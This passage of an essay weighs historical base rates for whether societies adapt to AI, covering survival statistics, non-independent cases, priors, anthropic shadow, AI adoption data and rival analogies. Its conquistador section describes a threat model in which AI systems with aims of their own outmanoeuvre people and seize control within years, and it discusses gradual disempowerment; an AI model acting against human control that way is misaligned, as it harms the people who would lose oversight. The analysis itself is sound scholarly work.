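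Whether a case is censored also depends on which outcome is measured. The effect of steam on British wages is complete, but its effect on the climate is not, because steam engines ran on coal and the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is still warming the planet. Much of the benefit of fossil fuels came early, while much of the harm may come later.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before all the patients have died. A standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case only for as long as it was observed. Archaeologists also use this method to study survival in past populations.

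Suppose ten countries adopt a technology, and we want to know how many will collapse within 100 years. Four last the full century, one collapses in year 30 and one in year 70. The other four adopted the technology more recently. We have observed two of them for 20 years and two for 50, and none has collapsed.

If we count the four recent adopters as successes, the failure rate is 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. If we ignore them, it is 2 out of 6, or 33 percent, but this discards the years that they did survive. The Kaplan–Meier method calculates the chance of surviving each collapse date and multiplies the results:

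S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …,

where d is the number of countries that collapse on a given date and n is the number still under observation just before it. In year 30 there are eight countries under observation, because two left the record at year 20. One collapses, so 7/8 survive. By year 70 two more have left the record, so there are five, and 4/5 survive. The chance of lasting the century is 7/8 × 4/5 = 0.70, which makes the failure rate 30 percent.

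The method counts only observed failures, so it would still give a survival rate of 100 percent for steam, electricity, computers and the internet if none of them had failed. But it would show that only steam and electricity provide evidence about what happens after a century.

It also assumes that unfinished cases face the same risks as finished ones did at the same age. That is reasonable for patients who joined a drug trial late, but less so for technologies, because the unfinished cases are all recent and may carry risks that steam and electricity did not.

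### A lifetime, a century or until recovery

There are good reasons for choosing at least three different windows, and they give different results.

| Window | Farming in Central Europe | Britain from 1760 | Electricity in America from 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working life (40 years) | Dates too imprecise to tell | Welfare down about 11 percent | Productivity gains only beginning |
| One century | Adults probably shorter than foragers | Welfare up about a quarter by 1850 | Large gains |
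| Until living standards recover | About 6,000 years for women's height, longer for men's | About 57 years | No general fall to recover from |

The British figures use Gallardo Albarrán's combined measure of welfare. At his growth rates, welfare would have returned to its 1760 level in about 1817.

A worker or a trade union would choose a window of one working life, because gains that arrive after a worker retires can't make up for lost wages. A politician deciding how much help displaced workers need would choose the same window. It is too short for judging a technology as a whole, since it would have ended just as the benefits of electricity were arriving.

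A century-long window would work better for a historian comparing several industrial transitions. It is long enough to include the delays that David described, and using the same length for every case makes it harder to choose convenient dates. People who care mainly about their grandchildren might choose it too. But a hundred years is arbitrary, and it is too short for the transition to farming or the full effects of climate change.

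The third window lasts until living standards recover, and its useful result is how long that takes. It suits a government that wants to know how long hardship might last, or anyone who thinks a long decline is worse than a short one. But it can't provide a success rate, because every transition that eventually recovers counts as a success, whether it took 50 years or 6,000.

Recovery time is also easy to underestimate if we count only the groups that have recovered. Suppose three displaced groups recovered after 10, 20 and 30 years, and two others are still worse off after 40. The average for the three that recovered is 20 years, but the median for all five is 30, and nobody yet knows how long the other two will take.

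Anyone who says that society will adapt to AI should therefore say by when. If the claim is about people who are working now, the relevant comparison is how past transitions looked after about 40 years, and by that measure industrial Britain counts as a failure.

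## How many independent cases are there?

The usual lists of technology transitions contain fewer independent cases than entries, which weakens any base rate drawn from them. Many of the technologies depended on one another, and many of the societies that adopted them copied their neighbours. Similarly, a pollster who asks both partners in fifty couples whether their household owns a car gets a hundred answers, but they are worth only about fifty.

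### Technologies that enabled one another

Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. Engineers later put steam engines on rails to move the coal, and in iron ships to carry freight across oceans. Bekar and colleagues describe a similar chain from electricity to computers to the internet.

Although one technology can make another possible and still turn out very differently, steam, railways and steamships are hard to treat as three separate results because historians judge them by the same figures. Someone who calls steam a success because British wages and life expectancy had risen by 1900 would cite the same figures for railways and steamships. If wages and life expectancy rose for some other reason, all three successes are in doubt.

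Counting each technology in a series separately can also understate the failure rate, because a society that collapses early never adopts the later ones. Suppose ten countries adopt steam power and five of them collapse. The other five then adopt railways and steamships without trouble. A historian who counts each adoption separately finds 20 cases and five failures, a failure rate of 25 percent, although half the countries collapsed.

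### Societies that copied one another

Counting countries gives a much larger sample than counting technologies. But few countries worked out for themselves how to use a new technology. Japan's government, for example, hired British engineers to help build the country's first railway, which opened in 1872.

Countries copied each other's social policies as well as their machines. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance for workers in 1883. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, visited Germany in 1908 to study its social insurance, and Parliament created a British scheme in 1911. The British scheme is therefore not fully independent evidence that industrial societies learn to protect their workers.

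Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. Edward Tylor's *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889) compared the marriage customs of about 350 peoples to find customs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. More than thirty of these peoples named parents after their children, so that a man might be known as "father of Mary". Fourteen of them also expected a husband to avoid his wife's relatives, where chance would have given four. Tylor hoped to infer from such patterns that the same causes were at work across all of humanity.

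The statistician Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the paper, objected that some peoples might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from common ancestors. If all fourteen had learned both customs from a single source, they were only one independent case of the two customs occurring together.

### Remedies from anthropology

One remedy is to choose societies that are as unrelated as possible. Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, drew on a survey of more than 1,250 societies. They grouped neighbouring societies with very similar cultures, then combined these groups into 200 provinces where language or culture suggested a shared history. In most cases they took one society from each province and tied it to a particular place and date. After they had dropped some provinces and split others, 186 societies remained. (Tasmania is missing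 because they could not tie it to a place and date.)

Murdock and White left out the English, French, Spanish and other colonising peoples of Europe because these peoples had influenced so many of the societies they ruled. Most accounts of technology transitions focus on the countries of these same peoples.

Even these 186 societies were not independent. Murdock and White arranged them in a line, with each one next to those closest to it in geography and culture. They tested how far apart in the line two societies had to be before they were no more alike than a random pair. For some traits, the resemblance lasted until societies were nine or ten places apart. A sample free of shared history would have contained only about 20 societies, which Murdock and White considered too few for reliable statistics.

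Shared history doesn't always exaggerate a result. In the full sample, societies that farmed were more likely to have political organisation above the local community, with a correlation of 0.457. White added in 2002 that the correlation averaged 0.527 in smaller samples chosen to reduce the effects of shared history. He still advised researchers to assume a smaller sample when working out how certain they could be. Related technology transitions might likewise give roughly the right failure rate, but with much less certainty than the same number of independent transitions would.

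In 1994, the anthropologist Ruth Mace and the biologist Mark Pagel proposed another remedy, which is to place societies on a family tree, often one based on language, and count changes instead of societies. Mace's *Introduction to Part II*, in a 2005 book on cultural diversity, gives an example of nine related cultures, four of which have changed in the same two ways. The four cultures count as one piece of evidence that the changes are connected if they inherited both changes from a common ancestor, but as four if the changes happened together on four separate occasions.

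This method can provide evidence for or against a suspected connection. Clare Holden and Mace tested whether keeping cattle was connected to tracing descent through the father. They compared a model in which the two traits changed independently with one in which each trait affected how quickly the other changed, and the second fitted the data better. Societies that adopted cattle were more likely to become patrilineal. Fiona Jordan and Mace used a family tree to check an apparent link between payments for brides and the ratio of boys to girls at birth. They found that the link reflected a cluster of African cultures that shared both traits.

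Family trees are harder to use when societies borrow heavily from each other. A simulation study listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography found that one method that uses these trees was sensitive to even small amounts of copying between societies. This seriously limits the use of such methods for industrial technologies, which most countries acquired by copying.

### Countries and towns as repeated evidence

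Economists have the same problem when they compare nations. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) found that geographical closeness and shared cultural ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between nations in measures of economic development and cultural values (*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*).

Claessens and colleagues simulated pairs of variables that had no causal connection but tended to be similar in neighbouring countries. When this tendency was strong, ordinary statistical tests wrongly found a connection up to 77 percent of the time, instead of the expected rate of about 5 percent. The researchers also reanalysed 12 published correlations between national characteristics. After they controlled for proximity and ancestry, half of the correlations were compatible with no connection.

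Researchers who study historical persistence try to trace present conditions to events centuries ago. One well-known study, for instance, argues that the slave trade still holds back African economies. In *Understanding Persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly adjusted 25 such studies for broad geographical trends and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) tested 30 studies with a new method that also allows for similarities between neighbouring places. Only two effects were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and two more at 10 percent. Conley and Kelly emphasise that the other effects might still be real, but that the available data can't settle the matter.

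In one of their simulations, they scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave nearby towns similar values. The variance of the average, which measures how much it would change from one run to the next, was about 20.5 times as large as it would have been for 250 unrelated towns, so the 250 towns carried about as much information as 12 independent ones.

### From 24 cases to three

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a larger set of related ones. If each case has variance σ², the average of n independent cases has variance σ²/n. When the cases are related, the variance of their average is

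(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two cases. A correlation of 0 means that one outcome is no help in predicting the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two always match. Setting this variance equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance for n_eff independent cases, gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Even a weak correlation between cases matters when there are many of them. In Conley and Kelly's simulation, the average correlation across all pairs of towns works out to only about 0.08, but that was enough to make 250 towns equivalent to 12 independent ones.

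Lipsey and colleagues' catalogue contains 24 general-purpose technologies. If the average correlation between their outcomes were 0.3, the effective sample size would be

24 / (1 + 23 × 0.3) = 24 / 7.9 ≈ 3.

Adding more technologies with the same average correlation of 0.3 would hardly help, because the effective sample size could never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Nobody has measured this correlation. If every technology on the list counts as a success, nobody can estimate it from the list either, because the outcomes don't vary. The figure has to come from judgement about how closely the histories were connected.

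An average correlation of 0.3 may be too high. The 24 technologies form 276 pairs, and many pairs combine technologies as distant as bronze and the internet. Suppose the technologies belong to six families of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family and none between families. The average over all pairs is then about 0.1, and the effective sample size is about seven. But a forecaster who relies mainly on technologies since 1800 should probably assume a higher correlation, because those technologies spread through many of the same countries within two centuries.

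The same discount applies to failures. A pessimist can't count the population busts in ten regions of early farming Europe as ten independent failures, because the farmers in these regions shared much of their ancestry and grew similar crops.

### What zero failures prove

Even if we generously count all 24 transitions as successes, the next one might still fail, just as a coin can land tails after three heads.

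The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of problem. It assumes that, before we see any cases, every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After n cases with f failures, the chance that the next case will be a failure is

(f + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. After 24 independent successes, the chance of failure is 1/26, or about 4 percent. After three, it is 1/5, or 20 percent.

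An assumption about the failure rate before seeing the evidence is called a prior, and Laplace's is not the only reasonable one. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and 100 percent. It amounts to adding half a failure and half a success, so the chance of failure next time is

(f + ½) / (n + 1).

This gives 2 percent after 24 independent successes and 12.5 percent after three.

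It also helps to know how high the failure rate could be without making the record very surprising. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases. It is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 12 percent for 24 cases and 63 percent for three. The table adds the intermediate case of seven.

| Average correlation | Effective sample size | Chance of failure next time (Laplace) | Chance of failure next time (Jeffreys) | 95 percent upper bound |
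|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 4 percent | 2 percent | 12 percent |
| 0.1 | About 7 | 11 percent | 6 percent | 35 percent |
| 0.3 | About 3 | 20 percent | 12.5 percent | 63 percent |

These figures are approximate, except in the top row. The effective sample size measures how precise an average is, and two sets of cases with the same average correlation can be related in different ways. The calculations also assume that AI is another case of the same kind.

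The prior has a large influence because there are no real failures to count. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary failure, while the Jeffreys prior adds half of one and so gives a lower estimate. The choice between them changes the estimate by about two percentage points with 24 independent cases, and by 7.5 points with three.

People with stronger opinions would disagree more. Suppose a pessimist starts with a prior worth five imaginary failures and five imaginary successes. After three real, independent successes, the pessimist would put the chance of failure at 5/13, or 38 percent, still far from an optimist's estimate. After 24, the figure would be 5/34, or 15 percent, which should be much closer to the optimist's.

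### Extinction and the anthropic shadow

A record of human survival has another problem, because nobody is left to record an extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the histories that nobody could observe because the would-be observers never existed or were already dead.

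In their main example, each period has a one-in-two chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption during one period. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of these. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50, or one in eleven, would have had an eruption. The true chance is therefore 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their records.

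If every eruption caused human extinction, people alive today would find none in human history. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that, for events certain to cause extinction, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning ignores important evidence, namely that people survived. Frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone, so survival is evidence that eruptions are rare.

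For example, suppose people have survived 11 periods and find that one of them contained an eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. Their chance of surviving all 11 periods would have been about 0.14 percent at the higher rate and 39 percent at the lower one, so survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1.

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors' records understate the higher eruption rate. At that rate, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely among surviving populations as among all populations. But this reduces the odds in favour of the lower rate only from about 280 to 1 to about 70 to 1. The lower rate also matches the frequency survivors observe, one eruption in 11 periods, and Thomas shows that the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true chance when the record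 is long enough.

Thomas also asks whether it matters that the survivors could not have seen a fatal eruption. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where no eruption on Earth could harm her. Both know everything about Earth's eruptions so far. Jill can treat this record as ordinary evidence because she would have survived to see a fatal eruption. The only relevant difference between what she knows and what Jack knows is who each of them is, and that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

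Evidence from survivors can be informative, depending on how they came to be in the sample, so survivorship bias doesn't necessarily support Ćirković and colleagues, even though it can seem to. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, the fact that they all reached 100 is no evidence about the diet. But if the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Thomas doesn't claim that Jack's situation is exactly like either study.

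Thomas's argument relies on an assumption that he defends but accepts is contentious. He treats the chance of an eruption like the chance that a coin lands heads, even though a fatal eruption would change how many people ever live. On some accounts of how to reason about one's own existence, that number matters and could change the answer.

Thomas seems to be right that survival is evidence, but a few transitions don't provide much of it. If five past transitions had each carried a one-in-five chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in three. On his view, survival is therefore three-to-one evidence that the transitions were harmless rather than that dangerous. If the anthropic shadow makes the record worthless, survival isn't evidence either way. Even three to one is modest, and someone with good reasons to expect danger could reasonably remain worried.

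The anthropic shadow does not apply to gradual disempowerment. People who had lost control of their economies and governments could still write about it, so the fact that this has never happened globally is ordinary evidence. But that evidence comes from the same small number of transitions.

### Forecasting from a mechanism

The optimist's best reply is that a forecast need not depend on counting cases. An engineer designing a new kind of bridge relies mainly on knowing how much weight steel can bear, not on the share of earlier bridges that stood. If we understood equally well why people adapt to new technologies, the small number of independent transitions would matter less.

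People may adapt because new work appears when machines take over old jobs, as it did for the young women who would once have become telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that had automated their switchboards with cities that had not. Nearby cities aren't fully independent either, but we can learn more about how adaptation works from this comparison than from adding another famous technology to a list.

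Copying can also help test a mechanism. Suppose societies with ploughs tend to share some other trait. Mace explains that if a distantly related society borrows the plough and then develops this trait too, this is some of the strongest evidence that the two are connected. Japan borrowed steam power and railways from countries with a very different history. If Japanese workers later gained for the same reasons as British workers, their experience would be good evidence for the mechanism.

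Knowledge of a mechanism affects the estimate through the prior. Suppose someone understands labour markets well enough to expect one failure in 20 transitions, and is as confident in that rate as if they had seen 20 cases. After seeing three successes, they would put the chance of failure at 1/23, or about 4 percent. Laplace's rule gives almost the same figure after 24 independent successes, but this person's confidence comes mostly from understanding the mechanism.

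This is a much better argument than an unbroken list of successes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that slow deployment gives people and institutions time to respond. But anyone who relies on a mechanism has to say when it works. This one depends on employers having other work to offer, which is why it worked for the young women but failed many handloom weavers and, eventually, horses.

Pessimists can't reject this kind of argument just because it rests on few cases. Kulveit and colleagues can't cite a past case in which humanity lost its influence, so they too argue from a mechanism, in which states and firms stop serving people once they no longer need human labour. Both their forecast and the optimist's depend on whether employers will still need people for enough of the work that AI creates.

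## Does AI belong in the class?

Past transitions can set a base rate for AI only if AI shares the features that determined their outcomes. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) argues that AI closely resembles earlier technologies, but accepts that if AI were a technology like no other, the absence of widespread job losses over the past two centuries would be "much less reassuring".

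AI could spread at a similar pace to steam and electricity but leave people with a different amount of work. People who debate whether AI belongs in the class often treat its speed of adoption and its effect on work as one question.

### The case for treating AI as normal

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate AI methods, applications and adoption. A better language model is a new method, and a program that uses it to help people write code is an application. Adoption happens as people and organisations change how they work. Each has its own timescale, so methods can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly.

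Law is a good example. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. A law firm needs a product that doesn't invent court cases, and its lawyers have to learn which tasks they can trust it with. The firm may also have to change how it charges clients if ten hours of work now takes one. A better model makes the product more reliable, but the firm still has to make any changes to its contracts itself.

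Slow adoption can also slow invention. When Narayanan presented the Knight First Amendment Institute essay at a World Bank conference, he argued that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example was the self-driving car, which took decades to develop.

According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. An AI that improved its own design would still need customers, electricity and permission from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing rapidly, and they don't count an impressive new model as evidence against their thesis. This makes the thesis hard to test by abilities alone, but they make some testable predictions, such as that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections.

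They expect people to spend much of their future working time telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. Narayanan cites radiology as a warning against predicting the end of a profession. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the number of radiologists to grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that the expected growth is because radiologists are still better than AI at some particular task, and suggests a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

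Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, similarly argued in 2024 that the transition to AI would probably take decades, citing the history of the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen's engine. Adoption was slow partly because early engines were too heavy to power vehicles.

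One argument against including AI is that people had to do all the work of fitting earlier technologies into the economy, such as redesigning factories around electric motors, while an AI system may be able to do some of the equivalent work itself. A skilled immigrant can often become useful within weeks by finding out where help is needed, and a publisher can replace a freelance illustrator with an image generator overnight. If AI becomes more like a new worker than a new machine, the history of machines will be a poor guide to how quickly the economy adapts to it.

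### How fast is AI spreading?

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares generative AI with electricity, the personal computer and the internet by counting the years since each one's first usable product. For AI, Esposito and Zhang choose GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The table shows the share of employed American adults who used each of the three newer technologies at work.

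| Technology | First usable product | Share using it at work | Years since first product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25 percent in 1984 | 7 |
| Personal computer | 1977 | 46 percent in 1993 | 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 42 percent in 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 45 percent in mid-2026 | 7 |

By this count AI has spread about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the personal computer. Electricity is harder to compare because its early figures measure power instead of how many people used it. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896.

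The comparison depends on the starting date. GPT-2 is an odd choice for the first usable AI product, because few people could have done useful work with it. If we start from the product that brought each technology to a mass market, AI took less than four years from ChatGPT in 2022 to reach 45 percent of workers, and the personal computer took 12 years from the IBM PC in 1981 to reach 46 percent. AI adoption then looks about three times as fast, though its pace is still much closer to the computer's than to an unprecedented one.

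Companies have adopted AI more slowly than their employees have. In a Census Bureau survey, 3.7 percent of American businesses with employees were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent were in October 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and that share rose from 17 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent in October 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to figures like these because "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a feature to millions of people in a day, but they may hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan said that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but that this use takes up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is 12 to 84 minutes.

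Working hours were a sensible measure of AI use when people mainly typed questions into a chatbot. They are less informative about an agent, an AI system that carries out a long task by itself. If an agent works all night on a program that its user checks in ten minutes, a survey of working hours will record only the ten minutes.

After publishing their essay in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, which Narayanan accepts as the exception to their framework. Agents have improved a great deal since the essay. As of December 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND,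 suggests two signs that governments should stop assuming a long timeline. One is that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and the other is that it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both are much closer than they were in early 2025.

AI's effects on employment are still small enough to be hard to find. Esposito and Zhang cite a Danish study that ruled out changes of more than 2 percent in earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI. They also compared American industries up to early 2026 and found no sign that industries more exposed to language models were losing more jobs. But another study they cite found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to other workers.

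Esposito and Zhang's model suggests why the totals might not have moved yet. In the model, a sudden 50 percent gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only about 0.2 percent and then recover. They point out that this dip is too small to distinguish from no effect in current payroll data.

The recovery results partly from the model's assumptions that every task AI performs still requires some paid human time for review, every product needs paid human maintenance, and every new product needs a human founder. These assumptions are reasonable for 2026, but the model can't show what would happen if AI also did the reviewing, maintenance and founding.

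So far, AI has spread at a pace within the range of the class, towards the fast end. That pace is good evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the gap between invention and adoption, at least for the AI of the past few years. It isn't evidence of whether people will still be needed once adoption is complete.

### The argument from human participation

Kulveit and colleagues base their case against including AI on this second point. They suggest that being needed may protect people even more than voting does. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, and workers influence what the economy produces by spending their wages.

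The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive because they relied on their people for money and military service. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education to promote growth, and both countries later became democracies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated police force would remove this check.

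Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, along with most other mental work, so the people it displaces might not have more complex tasks to move on to.

If they are right, the past successes all happened while societies still needed workers, which may not be true with AI. Suppose a drug proved safe in a thousand people with healthy kidneys. If the kidneys remove the drug from the body, doctors can infer little from those results about a patient whose kidneys have failed, and testing another thousand healthy people wouldn't help. In the same way, more examples of societies adapting while they needed workers can't show what happens when they don't.

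A difference between AI and past transitions is a reason to exclude AI from the class only if it plausibly affected how those transitions turned out. Otherwise, an optimist could object that a pessimist can always find some difference, even an irrelevant one such as every earlier transition having begun before the smartphone was invented. Being needed plausibly did affect outcomes, because employers and governments had obvious reasons to look after people they depended on. But it has never been enough to protect people, as the treatment of enslaved cotton workers shows.

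Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would solve an economic problem but create a political one. Citizens who lived on government payments would rely on elections and courts to protect them when the government had less need of their cooperation.

### General-purpose or revolutionary?

*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) offers a way to accept part of each side's case. Garfinkel argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually bring broad economic, military and political change gradually and unevenly. But he thinks AI could also become what he calls a revolutionary technology if it eventually replaces human labour in most areas. The only close parallels would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

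On this view, AI can belong to different classes at different times. Electricity and the computer may be good guides to the 2020s but not to a later period in which AI does most work. That would leave only two cases in the reference class. Both were slow to benefit ordinary people, so even this class gives limited support for optimism.

Neither farming nor industrialisation replaced human labour in general. Farming needed people to clear fields, plant and harvest. Industrial machines replaced muscles, but employers still needed people to run the machines and keep the accounts. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that even the Industrial Revolution is a significant enough comparison, because human brain power took over when machines replaced muscle power, and it is unclear what role brain power will have once machines replace that too. Farming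 and industry are the closest parallels in scale, but they don't test the mechanism that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

AI could belong in the revolutionary class even if its adoption is slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on speed alone, because a technology could take fifty years to spread and still leave most people without necessary work.

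Many AI researchers seem to expect a long delay of this kind. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that full automation of labour would not arrive until 2116. Some of the 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions, and the dates may already be out of date given recent progress. But the answers show that someone can expect adoption to be slow and still expect machines to end up doing all the work.

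### Growth modes, oil states and conquistadors

People who reject the usual class have proposed many others. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and to earlier computing in its continuity with the past. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups today's models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which have had both good and bad effects.

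The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of growth modes, each with its own typical growth rate. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, 900 years under farming, and 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 280 times faster with farming, then another 60 times faster with industry. If AI brought a speed-up in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

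AI might belong in this class because it could do for thinking what farming did for food production, raising the growth rate of the whole economy. The class suggests that AI would bring enormous wealth and leave very little time to adjust. People outside the new mode have often done badly, as foragers did when farmers took over their land. But the sequence contains only two changes of mode, and Hanson's figures for early output are educated guesses. We can also learn little from output about who controls it or benefits from it. The adoption data so far show nothing like a doubling time of months.

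*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future AI economy with states that depend on income from oil and other natural resources, which political scientists call rentier states. Such a government can use its oil money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal, and has less reason to educate everyone else. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies with income from AI would behave the same way. Of all the rival classes, rentier states are the closest to a test of what happens when rulers don't need most people's work.

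Oil-rich rentier states have tended to be less democratic, but researchers disagree about why. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Many citizens of the Gulf states are well off despite having little political power. Migrant workers there do much of the labour and have fewer rights, so being needed does not guarantee good treatment.

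Oman shows how a ruler's incentives can change. It had three schools in 1970, although it had been exporting oil for several years. Sultan Qaboos overthrew his father that year, during a rebellion in the south, and then spent oil money on hospitals, roads and hundreds of schools. If the rebellion was part of his reason, Omanis gained partly because they could still threaten their government. A ruler with an automated army would have less to fear from a rebellion, and so less reason to spend money on the public.

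The comparison is imperfect because every oil state still depends on people. It needs soldiers, officials and workers, and it sells its oil to countries whose economies run on human labour. Oil also can't write laws or manage a company. Judging by rentier states may therefore lead us to underestimate the danger from AI, but they also show that good institutions can survive when a government has sources of money other than taxes.

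In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compared AI to the Spanish conquistadors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Kokotajlo argued that a small group with better technology and more relevant experience can defeat a much larger society without first becoming richer or more numerous. If AI becomes a rival that is better than people at planning and strategy, the comparison suggests that people could lose control within a few years.

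Disease and local allies explain much of the Spanish success. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital before the final siege, and many thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought beside Cortés. Famous conquests are also a selective sample that leaves out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's 1528 expedition to Florida, in which about 300 men marched inland and only four of them reached Mexico. Cortés and Pizarro show that such a takeover is possible, but not how often one would happen.

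The comparison also assumes that AI systems would have aims of their own and act on them against people, as the conquistadors did. Developers can study and restrict an AI system before they release it, whereas the Aztecs couldn't inspect the Spaniards before they landed. Gradual disempowerment can happen without an enemy, so oil states are a more useful precedent for it than conquistadors.

### Reference class tennis

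An optimist may compare AI to electricity, someone else may reply with the conquistadors, and the optimist may then cite the internet. People interested in forecasting call this reference class tennis. Each side can point to a real similarity, so neither has to concede, and the argument can continue without anyone learning more about AI.

Kokotajlo was once enthusiastic about the outside view, which means forecasting an event from a comparison class of similar cases. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviewed a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams estimated the probability of hundreds of events, most of them less than a year away. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, taught some of its volunteers a set of forecasting principles in about an hour and asked which ones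 they used in each forecast. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. Kokotajlo concluded that people should take the outside view far more often than comes naturally.

Two years later Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for deferring to experts, dismissing ideas that sound strange, and adjusting a guess to correct for bias. The tournament had not shown that all of these worked, but the shared label made them seem supported by its results. He still liked reference classes, but he wanted people to name the method they were using so that others could ask which class they had chosen and why.

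The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test for whether a forecast counts as an outside view. If the new case differs from the members of the reference class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. He also pointed out that the outside view works best when the cases are plainly alike, as when predicting how late someone will buy Christmas presents from how late they bought them in earlier years.

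Defenders of the method reply that forecasters do well even when the right class isn't obvious. One question in the tournament was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. A forecaster could have looked at past deaths in that sea, disputes between the same countries, or territorial disputes in general. Every question allowed choices like these, yet the volunteers who used comparison classes tended to be more accurate. Imperfect classes can therefore be better than none, especially since people who rely on a detailed story about the future are often overconfident.

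This is a good reason to keep using history, but the tournament is limited evidence about AI. As Kokotajlo notes, its questions were mainly about politics over short periods, and such events become much harder to predict five or ten years ahead. The volunteers also received scores and could learn from their mistakes, but nobody has scored a forecast about the replacement of most human labour.

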